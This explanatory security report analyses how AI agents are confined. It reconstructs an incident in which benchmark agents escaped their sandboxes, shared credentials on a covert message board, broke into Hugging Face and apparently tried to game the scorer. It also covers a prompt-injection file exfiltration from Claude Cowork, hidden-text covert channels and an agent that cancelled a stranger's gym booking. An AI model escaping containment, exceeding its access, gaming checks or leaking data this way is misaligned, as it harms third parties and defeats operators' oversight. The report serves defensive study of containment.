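A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a sweep of the internal network. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The test ran until 4 July, when the agents' traffic took Artifactory down.

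The outage investigation uncovered the stolen administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked the credential the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet realize how important the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July.

### From the package service to Hugging Face

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt Artifactory. Later that day they set up a new message board, this time writing messages as directory names. On 9 July they took over a test environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left exposed to the internet, and used it as their outside base. Two agents also broke out of their containers into the virtual machines around them. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one of these agents from connecting directly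 to the internet, it bypassed them using further flaws in Artifactory.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to expose its secrets. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers).

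The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and copied four private code repositories. In the summary Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the benchmark and a similar benchmark.

A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

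Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR thinks most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so hundreds of agents may have attacked another company to get past a check that did not exist.

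### Eleven days to find the source

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company published this notice on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data.

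On 19 July, more than eleven days after the agents regained internet access, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems had triggered the alert, and nobody yet had reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

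### Why the incident gives no rate for ordinary agents

A company cannot use this case to estimate how often its own agents would behave this way. The main model was a research prototype trained to persist, and it ran without production safeguards and with only a light system prompt. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow, and many had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its production safeguards make such behaviour much rarer. Even under test conditions, only about 1,200 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents joined the main message board.

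The weaknesses in the infrastructure are easier to generalise from. An agent that an attacker has hijacked through prompt injection could also use a shared package service to reach the internet. The case also shows what current models can do when nothing in the model layer restrains them, and a containment boundary has to be designed for that situation.

### Nearly 300 hours of review for 4.5 days of attack

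Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, a span of about 4.5 days. The true number is higher, since this counts only the actions the company could reconstruct.

average rate = 17,600 ÷ 6,466 ≈ 2.7 actions a minute

If a person spent one minute on each action, then

review time = 17,600 minutes ≈ 290 hours

One reviewer would need more than seven 40-hour weeks. Keeping up with the attack as it happened would have taken three people on duty around the clock. The average also hides the busiest periods. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's report, gives the daily counts used to calculate the review times below.

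| Date | Recovered actions | Review time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 63 hours |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 19 hours |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 128 hours |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 65 hours |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 19 hours |

On Saturday 11 July, the rate was above five actions a minute, which would have needed six reviewers around the clock. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that, according to Hugging Face, most of the actions failed. The reviewers would therefore have spent most of their time on dead ends, and their main task would have been to pick out the few actions that mattered.

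Grouping related actions shortens the review. Hugging Face sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would take about 105 hours to review at a minute each. One person would still have to read without a break for almost the whole attack, and another system would have to group the actions first. A company that wants people to approve an agent's actions therefore has to reserve approval for a few consequential ones and rely on enforced limits for the rest.

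Speed also matters after an alert. OpenAI's tool raised its alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, early on a Sunday morning in California. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, which is not obviously slow for a Sunday. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account.

Defenders can also use AI to work faster. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse its log of the attack and finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to handle real attack code, so it switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

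METR had more evidence to review, about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each were only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI, and they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts.

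This solved the volume problem but made the results harder to trust. The analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, including one that left out a large amount of data. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading account. For this reason, METR's more detailed claims about what the agents were thinking deserve more caution than its message counts.

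Attackers who deliberately use agents get the same speed. Anthropic reported that a group it believes to be backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with little human intervention, and got into a few of them. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack in which a criminal's agents did work that would normally take teams of people around two weeks. Security Magazine reports an AI-assisted intrusion that took less than an hour. These cases show that speed outside the laboratory, although people chose the targets.

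The techniques are mostly familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the operator's speed and autonomy are new. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's compatible conclusion that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders. A company that might once have had days to replace a stolen password now has hours, unless the password is of little use to the thief.

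### When a refusal doesn't end the attempt

Many security measures work by making an attack tedious. A human intruder who has failed two hundred times may well give up or try an easier target. An agent will keep trying until its budget runs out, and each attempt uses very little of that budget.

The agents in the July incident persisted most on tasks they could not do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

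(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The 198 may not all be impossible, since a later model may solve some. But METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, which is well above 22%. Either that estimate is too high or models have obtained some flags by other routes. In both cases the association with difficulty is strong, so companies can take the easy precaution of checking that the agent can complete its task with the access it has. The spreadsheet agent in May started looking for a way out because someone had given it links it couldn't open.

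OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and end up on the message board. A cap on an agent's running time or reasoning usually exists to control costs, but it also limits how long the agent can look for gaps.

Agents' persistence also makes partial repairs fail sooner. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for no more than about a day once testing resumed. The new message board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, not the credential that OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI had fixed the faults it knew about, but the agents still shared a service that could reach the internet, and they kept probing it until they found other faults.

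The agents did not get past barriers in which they could find no gap. Hugging Face's systems refused one GPT-5.6 agent's requests for wider access to a cluster, and the agent got no further by that route. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents noticed the errors and waited, while another posted that the route no longer worked. Despite days of work by hundreds of agents, they found no general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied.

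The agents also sometimes held back. According to a Hugging Face employee whom Forlini quotes, every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems carried a setting that simulates the action without performing it. In another case, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this was social engineering. Defenders could not have counted on this restraint, since METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did.

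### One agent's discovery reaches all of them

OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to keep each agent's mistakes and discoveries from reaching other agents. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, or roughly ten a minute. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

A simple calculation shows why sharing matters so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they cannot communicate, about six of them escape:

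1,200 × 0.005 = 6

If they can communicate, a single success is enough for everyone, and

probability of at least one success = 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

So a leak that would have released six agents almost certainly releases all 1,200. The formula is too pessimistic here because it assumes that the agents' chances are independent, but copies of one model tend to try the same things and so are more likely to fail together. Still, the probability would have to be much lower before the shared channel stopped mattering.

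The real agents spread discoveries quickly. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, one agent confirmed that it could read files from Hugging Face's server. About 20% of the agents on the board were already working on Hugging Face by then, and over 90% eventually took part. A GPT-5.6 agent read protected data using a credential it had picked up from the board.

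Spreading the work also makes each agent less conspicuous. The 17,600 recovered actions average about 25 for each of the 700 attackers. That figure is only rough, because the work was certainly divided unevenly and Hugging Face recovered only part of the activity. Still, a limit on each agent's actions would have missed many of the attackers, while a limit on the whole group's traffic would have been much more likely to catch them.

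Other agents can also use what an agent learned after its run ends. One agent running low on budget passed its notes to another with the same task and far more budget left. The second agent divided the research into projects and sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents left scripts that reported on the scorer after their own runs ended, which gave the group information that no agent working alone could have obtained.

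On 19 July, in a separate test, agents built on a different OpenAI model found that earlier agents had left a protected signing key in Artifactory, along with the means to decrypt it and code for using it. The new agents used these to regain administrator access. After shutting an agent down, someone therefore also has to clear every place it could have written to and replace any key it could have copied.

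The agents' collaboration was often clumsy. They overwrote each other's work, impersonated one another by accident, and acted on bad theories about when their containers would restart. One tried a risky experiment at another's urging and never came back. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped. But sharing a credential requires very little coordination, and credential sharing alone advanced the attack considerably.

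### Permitted steps that add up to an escape

The agents created the first message board in May without breaking into anything. OpenAI had given them a shared Artifactory credential for installing packages, and they used it to write files and read what was there. A reviewer who looked at each action separately would have had little reason to object, but together the actions ended the isolation between agents, which was one of the main purposes of the sandboxes.

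The number of possible action sequences grows much faster than the number of permissions. An agent with 20 permitted actions can combine them into 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of five. Nearly all of these will be harmless, but a security team that has approved each of the 20 actions has not examined the sequences, and could not check them all individually.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took plainly unauthorised steps, using strangers' credentials and exploiting flaws, but they relied on ordinary functions in between. For instance, they passed instructions and results through public datasets on Hugging Face, where uploads and downloads are routine.

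Network connections combine in a similar way. The rule against direct internet access was correct as written, but it left open an indirect path through Artifactory. Each permitted connection can look safe on its own, even when together they form a path to the internet. To find everything an agent can reach, a defender has to follow the connections through every intermediate service and assume that the agent might take control of any of them. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion and is now restricting indirect routes as well as direct ones.

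OpenAI's staff also had difficulty seeing the events as a sequence, and dealt with the warnings of May, June and July one at a time. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response. The June decision to let the test continue is the hardest to defend, because by then the responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network. A standing rule to halt all similar tests after a second breach of isolation could have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before any agents were inside Hugging Face.

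## How are an agent's code, files and network connections confined?

OpenAI's agents each ran in a container with no direct internet connection, but they got out, mainly through a package service they were supposed to use. A boundary has to limit the code an agent runs, the files that code can read and write, and the connections it can open, and a gap in one limit tends to make the others ineffective. According to Anthropic's documentation for the sandbox in Claude Code, a compromised agent with unrestricted network access can send out private keys it finds on the disk, and one with unrestricted disk access can alter another program that has network access and use that program's connection.

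### Why the limits sit below the agent

Limits are easiest to put in the harness, which can inspect each command before running it. A company might configure the harness of the agent fixing the parser bug to accept only the command that runs the project's tests. But a test script can start other programs, which the harness doesn't check. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* considers checks at this level insufficient, because the application cannot see or control what a subprocess does. A limit enforced in the operating system's kernel or beneath it covers every program, however it started.

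### From a shared kernel to a separate machine

Isolation methods use different software to enforce the boundary, so they differ in what an agent can reach if that software has a flaw. The methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, are operating-system sandboxes, containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines.

An operating-system sandbox restricts ordinary programs on an ordinary computer. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt, which checks a program's requests against a policy. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap gives a program a private view of the files and the network, and the program cannot open anything outside that view. A system-call filter, such as Linux's seccomp, also blocks whole kinds of request to the kernel. These sandboxes start almost instantly and work without administrator rights, which developers often lack, as *Sandlock* (2026) points out. But the computer's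 own kernel enforces the boundary, so a kernel flaw could expose the whole machine.

A container gives a program its own files, process list and network view, but the program still sends its requests straight to the host's kernel. All containers on the host share that kernel, so a bug in it affects all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). On a server that runs many customers' agents, an agent that escapes its container can expose other customers' work.

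How well a container isolates an agent depends heavily on its settings. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a hardened configuration that removes administrative powers, makes the container's system files read-only, cuts off the network, and caps memory and the number of processes. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks only about 44 of more than 300 system calls by default.

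Google's gVisor is a user-space kernel, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), one part of gVisor, the Sentry, carries out most system calls itself, and the other, the Gofer, handles files for the Sentry. Hostile code would have to exploit gVisor first, and even then would have only limited access to the host's kernel.

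gVisor's main cost is speed. According to Anthropic, pure calculation runs at almost full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that opens and closes many files can take 10 to 200 times as long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test run takes 60 seconds, 2 of which go on opening and closing files:

at 10 times slower: 58 + 2 × 10 = 78 seconds

at 200 times slower: 58 + 2 × 200 = 458 seconds

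The slowdown could be tolerable for one project and make another almost unusable.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate the virtual machine from the host. Code that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor (or virtual machine monitor), the software that runs the virtual machine and imitates its devices.

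A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer, while a microVM leaves out nearly all the devices. Firecracker, a microVM monitor that Amazon's cloud uses, starts a machine in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, so it is practical to start a new machine for every job. *Tracekit Box* also uses Firecracker because it lets the host control exactly which communication channels the guest has.

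| Method | What enforces the boundary | What a flaw there exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's kernel, applying a policy to each process | The whole computer | Very little overhead |
| Container | The host's kernel, giving each container its own view | The host and its other containers | Careful configuration |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A second kernel running as an ordinary program | Limited access to the host's kernel | Slow file operations |
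| MicroVM | The processor and a small virtual machine monitor | The host | A separate kernel for every job |
| Full virtual machine | The processor and a larger hypervisor | The host | Slower start and more memory |

A full virtual machine is not necessarily safer than a microVM, because its extra device software can contain flaws. Anthropic also warns that virtual machines are not necessarily more secure than gVisor. *SideKernel* (2026) treats containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares with microVMs, because Seatbelt relies on the host's kernel but also enforces a policy inside it.

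### What measurements add to the ranking

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five sandbox products on one server, trying 28 ways of reading identifying facts about the host, such as its processor model and disk serial numbers. The container product revealed ten facts, and gVisor revealed two. One of the three microVM products revealed one, and the other two revealed none.

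They also counted the vulnerabilities published in the two years to May 2026. All four in runc, the program that starts the containers, could help an attacker escape, and none of gVisor's three could. Firecracker had two that could help an attacker escape, and Cloud Hypervisor, another virtual machine monitor, had one. These three all appeared in 2026, and none came with a published exploit that ran code on the host.

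In the same period, the Linux kernel accumulated about 3,500 published vulnerabilities. Many don't affect a given server, but a container is exposed to every one that an ordinary program on the host could trigger.

These vulnerability counts partly depend on how hard people have looked. The monitor in one microVM product had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no documented programme of automated bug-hunting. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it unranked because nobody could tell whether it was secure or just hadn't been examined.

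A product's security can also depend more on its maker's choices than on its type of isolation. One microVM product had used the same version of its monitor for at least 471 days and so lacked fixes for two serious vulnerabilities. The container product installed a current version of runc by default, but its makers had hard-coded a privileged mode that switched off Docker's usual system-call filter. Customers could restore the filter only by changing the source code.

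### What the agent can read and change on disk

In a container or virtual machine, the agent's code can reach only the host folders that someone has mounted, or made visible inside it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, mounts a settings folder and a workspace folder that the user selects, and hides everything else on the computer.

Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. By default, commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but they can read almost the entire computer, including credential files. In the phishing exercise at Anthropic, the malicious prompt contained instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits on Claude's environment could have prevented this, by keeping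 the file out of reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

Permissions can also vary by folder. Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. For the parser bug, a company could mount its shared libraries read-only and the repository read-write. Forbidding deletion prevents some accidents during clean-up, but an agent with write access could still overwrite a file with useless content. An overlay filesystem protects better against this because it stores changes in a separate layer that a person can inspect, apply or discard. *Tracekit Box* uses a similar approach and controls, file by file, which changes leave the sandbox.

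Symbolic links complicate any rule that limits an agent to certain folders. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. Anthropic warns that software must follow the link to its real destination before checking whether the agent may access that location.

The permissions an agent needs can also change during a task. In an example from *Sandlock*, installing a package requires network access and permission to write to the package folder, but the tests that follow should have neither. *Sandlock* argues that the host should be able to tighten permissions without restarting the agent's work.

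### Files that other programs trust

An agent confined to one folder can still affect the rest of the computer if a program outside the sandbox reads that folder and acts on what it finds. Many development tools do this. A code editor may load settings from the project, and a version-control system may run hooks, which are small scripts stored alongside the project's code. If an agent can change one of these files, it can leave a command that an unrestricted program later runs outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox enforces every rule.

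NVIDIA lists three mandatory controls: limits on outbound network connections, a ban on writing outside the workspace, and a block on changes to the agent's configuration files. It says users should have to edit these files by hand, not just approve the agent's change in a dialogue box. Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings, hooks and extensions, as well as shell start-up files and some editor settings. Users can lift this protection only by turning off file isolation altogether.

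Lists of protected files can have gaps. Anthropic also publishes its sandbox software as a separate tool that can enclose a whole program. On macOS, this tool checks its list whenever a program tries to write to a file. On Linux, it builds the list once, at launch, so the list misses files in projects that the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic tells users to review such files after unattended runs.

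No list can protect the code the agent is there to change. If a developer pulls the parser fix onto a laptop and runs the tests outside the sandbox, the agent's code runs with all of the developer's access. The developer therefore has to review the code first or run the tests in a sandbox too.

When someone opens an unfamiliar project in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up and ran a hook that an attacker had put there before it asked the question. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading or running a project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet.

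### How a connection gets out

When the coding agent needs to download a package, its command starts with no network access at all. Claude Code's sandbox then handles the connection in these steps:

1. The sandbox removes every direct route. On Linux, the command runs in a private network that connects to nothing. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks connections to anything except a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others.
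2. The command asks the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, to connect to the package registry.
3. The proxy compares the registry's hostname with the allowlist, which is empty at first. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the connection or holds it until the user or a classifier decides, depending on the settings.
4. The proxy looks up the numerical address behind the name. It normally refuses if the name leads only to the user's own computer or to other local addresses, such as the one where cloud servers publish information about themselves.
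5. The proxy opens the connection and passes the traffic along.

Without the first step, a program could bypass the allowlist by ignoring the proxy and connecting directly. The first step leaves such a program with no connection, which also blocks some legitimate tools. Most database drivers, for example, cannot use the proxy and fail even when the user has approved their destination. Users can run such tools outside the sandbox, but then neither the file limits nor the network limits apply.

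A program can send data out through a domain name lookup by putting the data in the name, which reaches whoever runs the server for that domain. NVIDIA recommends permitting lookups only through designated, trusted servers. Anthropic's hardened container has no network, so direct lookups fail inside it and the proxy outside resolves names instead.

Even a correct allowlist leaves some gaps. *Sandlock* notes that filtering by IP address isn't enough, because approved and hostile services can share an address. Filtering by hostname is more precise, but the program making the request supplies the name, and by default the proxy cannot read encrypted traffic to check it. Code in the sandbox may therefore be able to name an approved site and reach another. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can prevent this, but the sandboxed programs must trust its certificate, and the proxy then handles everyone's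 passwords and messages unencrypted.

The filter also has to cover every route to the network. Claude Code's domain list limits which domains shell commands can reach, but its built-in web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules. Pirch and colleagues argue for uniform limits on browsing, email, messaging and shell commands, because an attacker will use whichever one is unrestricted. Of the four agents they tested, only NemoClaw stopped attackers from fetching arbitrary web pages, and it could still send unauthorised messages.

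### An approved address that accepted anyone's files

In January 2026, users' files could leak from Claude Cowork even though its allowlist worked as written. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) credits the security company PromptArmor with the discovery.

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, so the API's address was on the allowlist. In the demonstrated attack, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

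Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, describes this as an existing, unrepaired flaw in Claude that also affected the newly released Cowork. If so, Anthropic could have learned from it before the launch.

Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as granting access to every function available at that destination, whereas it had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. The entry for its API allowed Cowork to consult the model, but also to store files in any customer's account. An entry for a public code host would similarly allow an agent to download a library and to publish the company's source code. OpenAI also advises companies to treat each tool integration as a grant of capability. A company therefore needs to check whether a stranger could receive data at each destination on its allowlist.

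To fix the leak, Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic could not easily run the check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program using the API.

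The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine with the code it restricts, which makes it harder to meet the Anderson panel's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained full control of the guest system. Such an agent could presumably interfere with the proxy too. The fix still stops the demonstrated attack, which did not require full control of the guest system.

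### Channels nobody meant to provide

Even when each approved function is narrow, an agent that can send messages can leak data through what Lampson called covert channels, which were not intended for communication. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) considers a message that carries stolen data even though it goes to an approved destination, contains no recognisable secret and looks ordinary to a person. Images and audio can hide more data than text because much of their detail can change without anyone noticing.

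Even plain text has plenty of room. If a writer makes *n* choices, each among *k* equally natural wordings, then

hidden information = *n* × log₂ *k* bits

An agent could leak a strong 256-bit encryption key by choosing among four wordings 128 times, since each choice can carry two bits. A long pull request could contain that many choices and still read normally, although the recipient would need to know which bits each wording stands for. A scan for passwords would not detect the leak. A company can restrict messages to a fixed format, which makes agents less useful, or keep the most valuable secrets away from agents.

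Sandboxes can also leak information through shared hardware. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* examines containers and virtual machines that use the same stored files. When one of them reads a file, the computer keeps a copy in fast memory, so the next read is faster. By timing its own reads, a program in another sandbox may be able to work out which files have been read. gVisor gives each container its own kernel state but does not remove this effect when containers start from the same image. Giving each sandbox its own copy of the files would reduce the leak but use more memory and storage. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left such timing attacks out of their comparison, so their results are of little use for judging servers that several customers share.

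Shared services are a more practical concern for most companies because they can carry far more data. Over a thousand agents used OpenAI's package service as a message board. CoSAI advises treating every permitted channel as a possible leak, including the agent's connection to the model, since some providers let the model fetch web pages.

### Three Anthropic products

Anthropic confines each of its three main agent products differently. Claude.ai, its chat service, runs code on the company's servers. Claude Code and Cowork both run on the user's computer, but they serve people with different skills.

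| | Claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Virtual machine |
| Usefulness | Runs code and creates files, but has no lasting workspace or access to the user's disk | Works on local projects with the developer's own tools | Does general office work in a chosen folder |
| Cost | Starting a container | Little delay, but the user must understand shell commands | Starting a full virtual machine |
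| Blast radius | The container on the server | The local workspace | The mounted workspace |

Anthropic's principle is to match the strength of isolation to how well the user can supervise the agent. A developer can usually judge whether a shell command is dangerous, but many office workers cannot, so Cowork needs a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on their approval.

The blast radius given for Claude Code is optimistic unless the tool is configured carefully. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default. When on, it covers only shell commands, while the built-in file tools, hooks and local extensions run outside it. If a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Claude can also ask to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks.

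Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the stricter settings would be the default. The sandbox did well on their principle of psychological acceptability, which favours fewer obstacles, because it reduced permission prompts by 84%. The main reason to use the strict settings is that a developer who sees fewer prompts relies more on the boundary.

Cowork's first version was stricter because the whole agent loop, including the harness, ran inside the virtual machine. No process outside had the authority to let a command escape the boundary, so a persuasive prompt or a careless click could not lead to an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, all of Cowork stopped working, and Claude could not help diagnose the fault.

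Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It says this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and connections available to the agent's code. That is reasonable for code the agent writes, but the harness now runs outside the virtual machine, so a flaw in the harness could expose more than before.

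Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, programs that give an agent additional tools, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed access to databases on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install, and administrators decide which ones to allow. If a company allows a powerful one, the agent could do damage beyond the mounted folder. Another drawback of the virtual machine for companies is that their security software cannot monitor what happens inside it.

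### Well-tested parts and home-made ones

Anthropic wrote the allowlist proxy that failed and the code that had the pre-consent flaws. The standard components, which were hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp, did not fail. Anthropic attributes this to the years of attacks that the standard components have survived. Before launching code execution in Claude.ai, it had focused its review on the components it built itself.

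Age is probably only part of the explanation. An established firewall that filtered by destination would also have let the Cowork upload through, because the destination was approved. Stopping the upload required checking whose account the files were going to, which a standard destination filter doesn't do. Custom components often handle decisions specific to agents, so they would fail more often even if they were as well written as established ones.

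Standard products are not reliably safe either. Artifactory was an established commercial product, but it was designed to deliver packages, and OpenAI was relying on it to contain agents trained to attack software. The escape vulnerabilities in runc and Firecracker show that even components built for isolation need to be updated promptly. Anthropic's finding also comes from one company's known incidents, which cannot include flaws that nobody has noticed. The finding supports using standard components for the jobs they were designed for, but it is weaker evidence that any well-known product will make a good boundary.

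Outsiders often have trouble checking any of this. Willison complains that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not find out which version of Firecracker one cloud provider was running.

CoSAI recommends that operators confirm before every run that the sandbox blocks forbidden connections and file access. This matters because a sandbox can start normally without loading the operator's rules. For example, Anthropic's standalone sandbox tool starts with its built-in restrictions if the settings file is missing from the default location.

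## How are an agent's credentials and permissions limited?

A sandbox can block an agent from a gym's booking site, but an agent that books gym classes needs access to it. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an agent had cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that a man called Andrew was running on Anthropic's Claude model. Before that, it had found a flaw that let it book classes further ahead than the gym allowed, by months according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and by several weeks according to PBS.

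Andrew then asked the agent to move him up a waitlist. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that the agent noticed the missing check on cancellations and tested it by cancelling the place of the first person on the list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to undo the cancellation, the site returned an error. The agent apologised and wrote that it should have used a dry run.

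The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded the next day, classing the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks and urged people to review what their agents do, particularly where other users might be affected. It also told organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in those services.

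CoSAI uses the case to distinguish whether an agent can reach a system from what it may do there. The agent was rightly allowed to reach the booking site, which it needed, but nobody had enforced limits on what it could do there. CoSAI therefore calls this a failure of authority and reserves the word "containment" for isolation. But a rule about whose reservations an agent can cancel also limits what the agent can do. The difference is that a sandbox can't enforce this rule, because it checks only whether the agent is permitted to connect to the site.

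### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an action, and the system allows the action because of the program's identity or where it runs. For example, a command typed into a developer's terminal can use every file and logged-in account the developer has, whatever the developer started it for.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) explains the danger with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file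 as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

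The gym's booking server was in much the same position as the compiler. It could change every reservation, and it used that power for a caller who was entitled to change only one. A company's agent can have the same problem. Goel describes an agent that serves a whole organisation using broad enterprise credentials. When an employee who cannot open a particular repository asks for its contents, the agent fetches them.

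Capabilities give less protection when the deputy is a language model, because text the agent reads may lead it to combine capabilities it legitimately holds. For example, an agent may have one capability for reading private code and another for posting in public, and use the two together.

The simplest remedy is to take away authority that the task doesn't need. After Goel removed the stored credentials that his test agent had been reading, the agent took about 23 seconds longer but still completed every task, so it evidently didn't need them. Many real tasks do need a credential, and the company then has to provide one without recreating the problem.

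### From the user's request to the server's check

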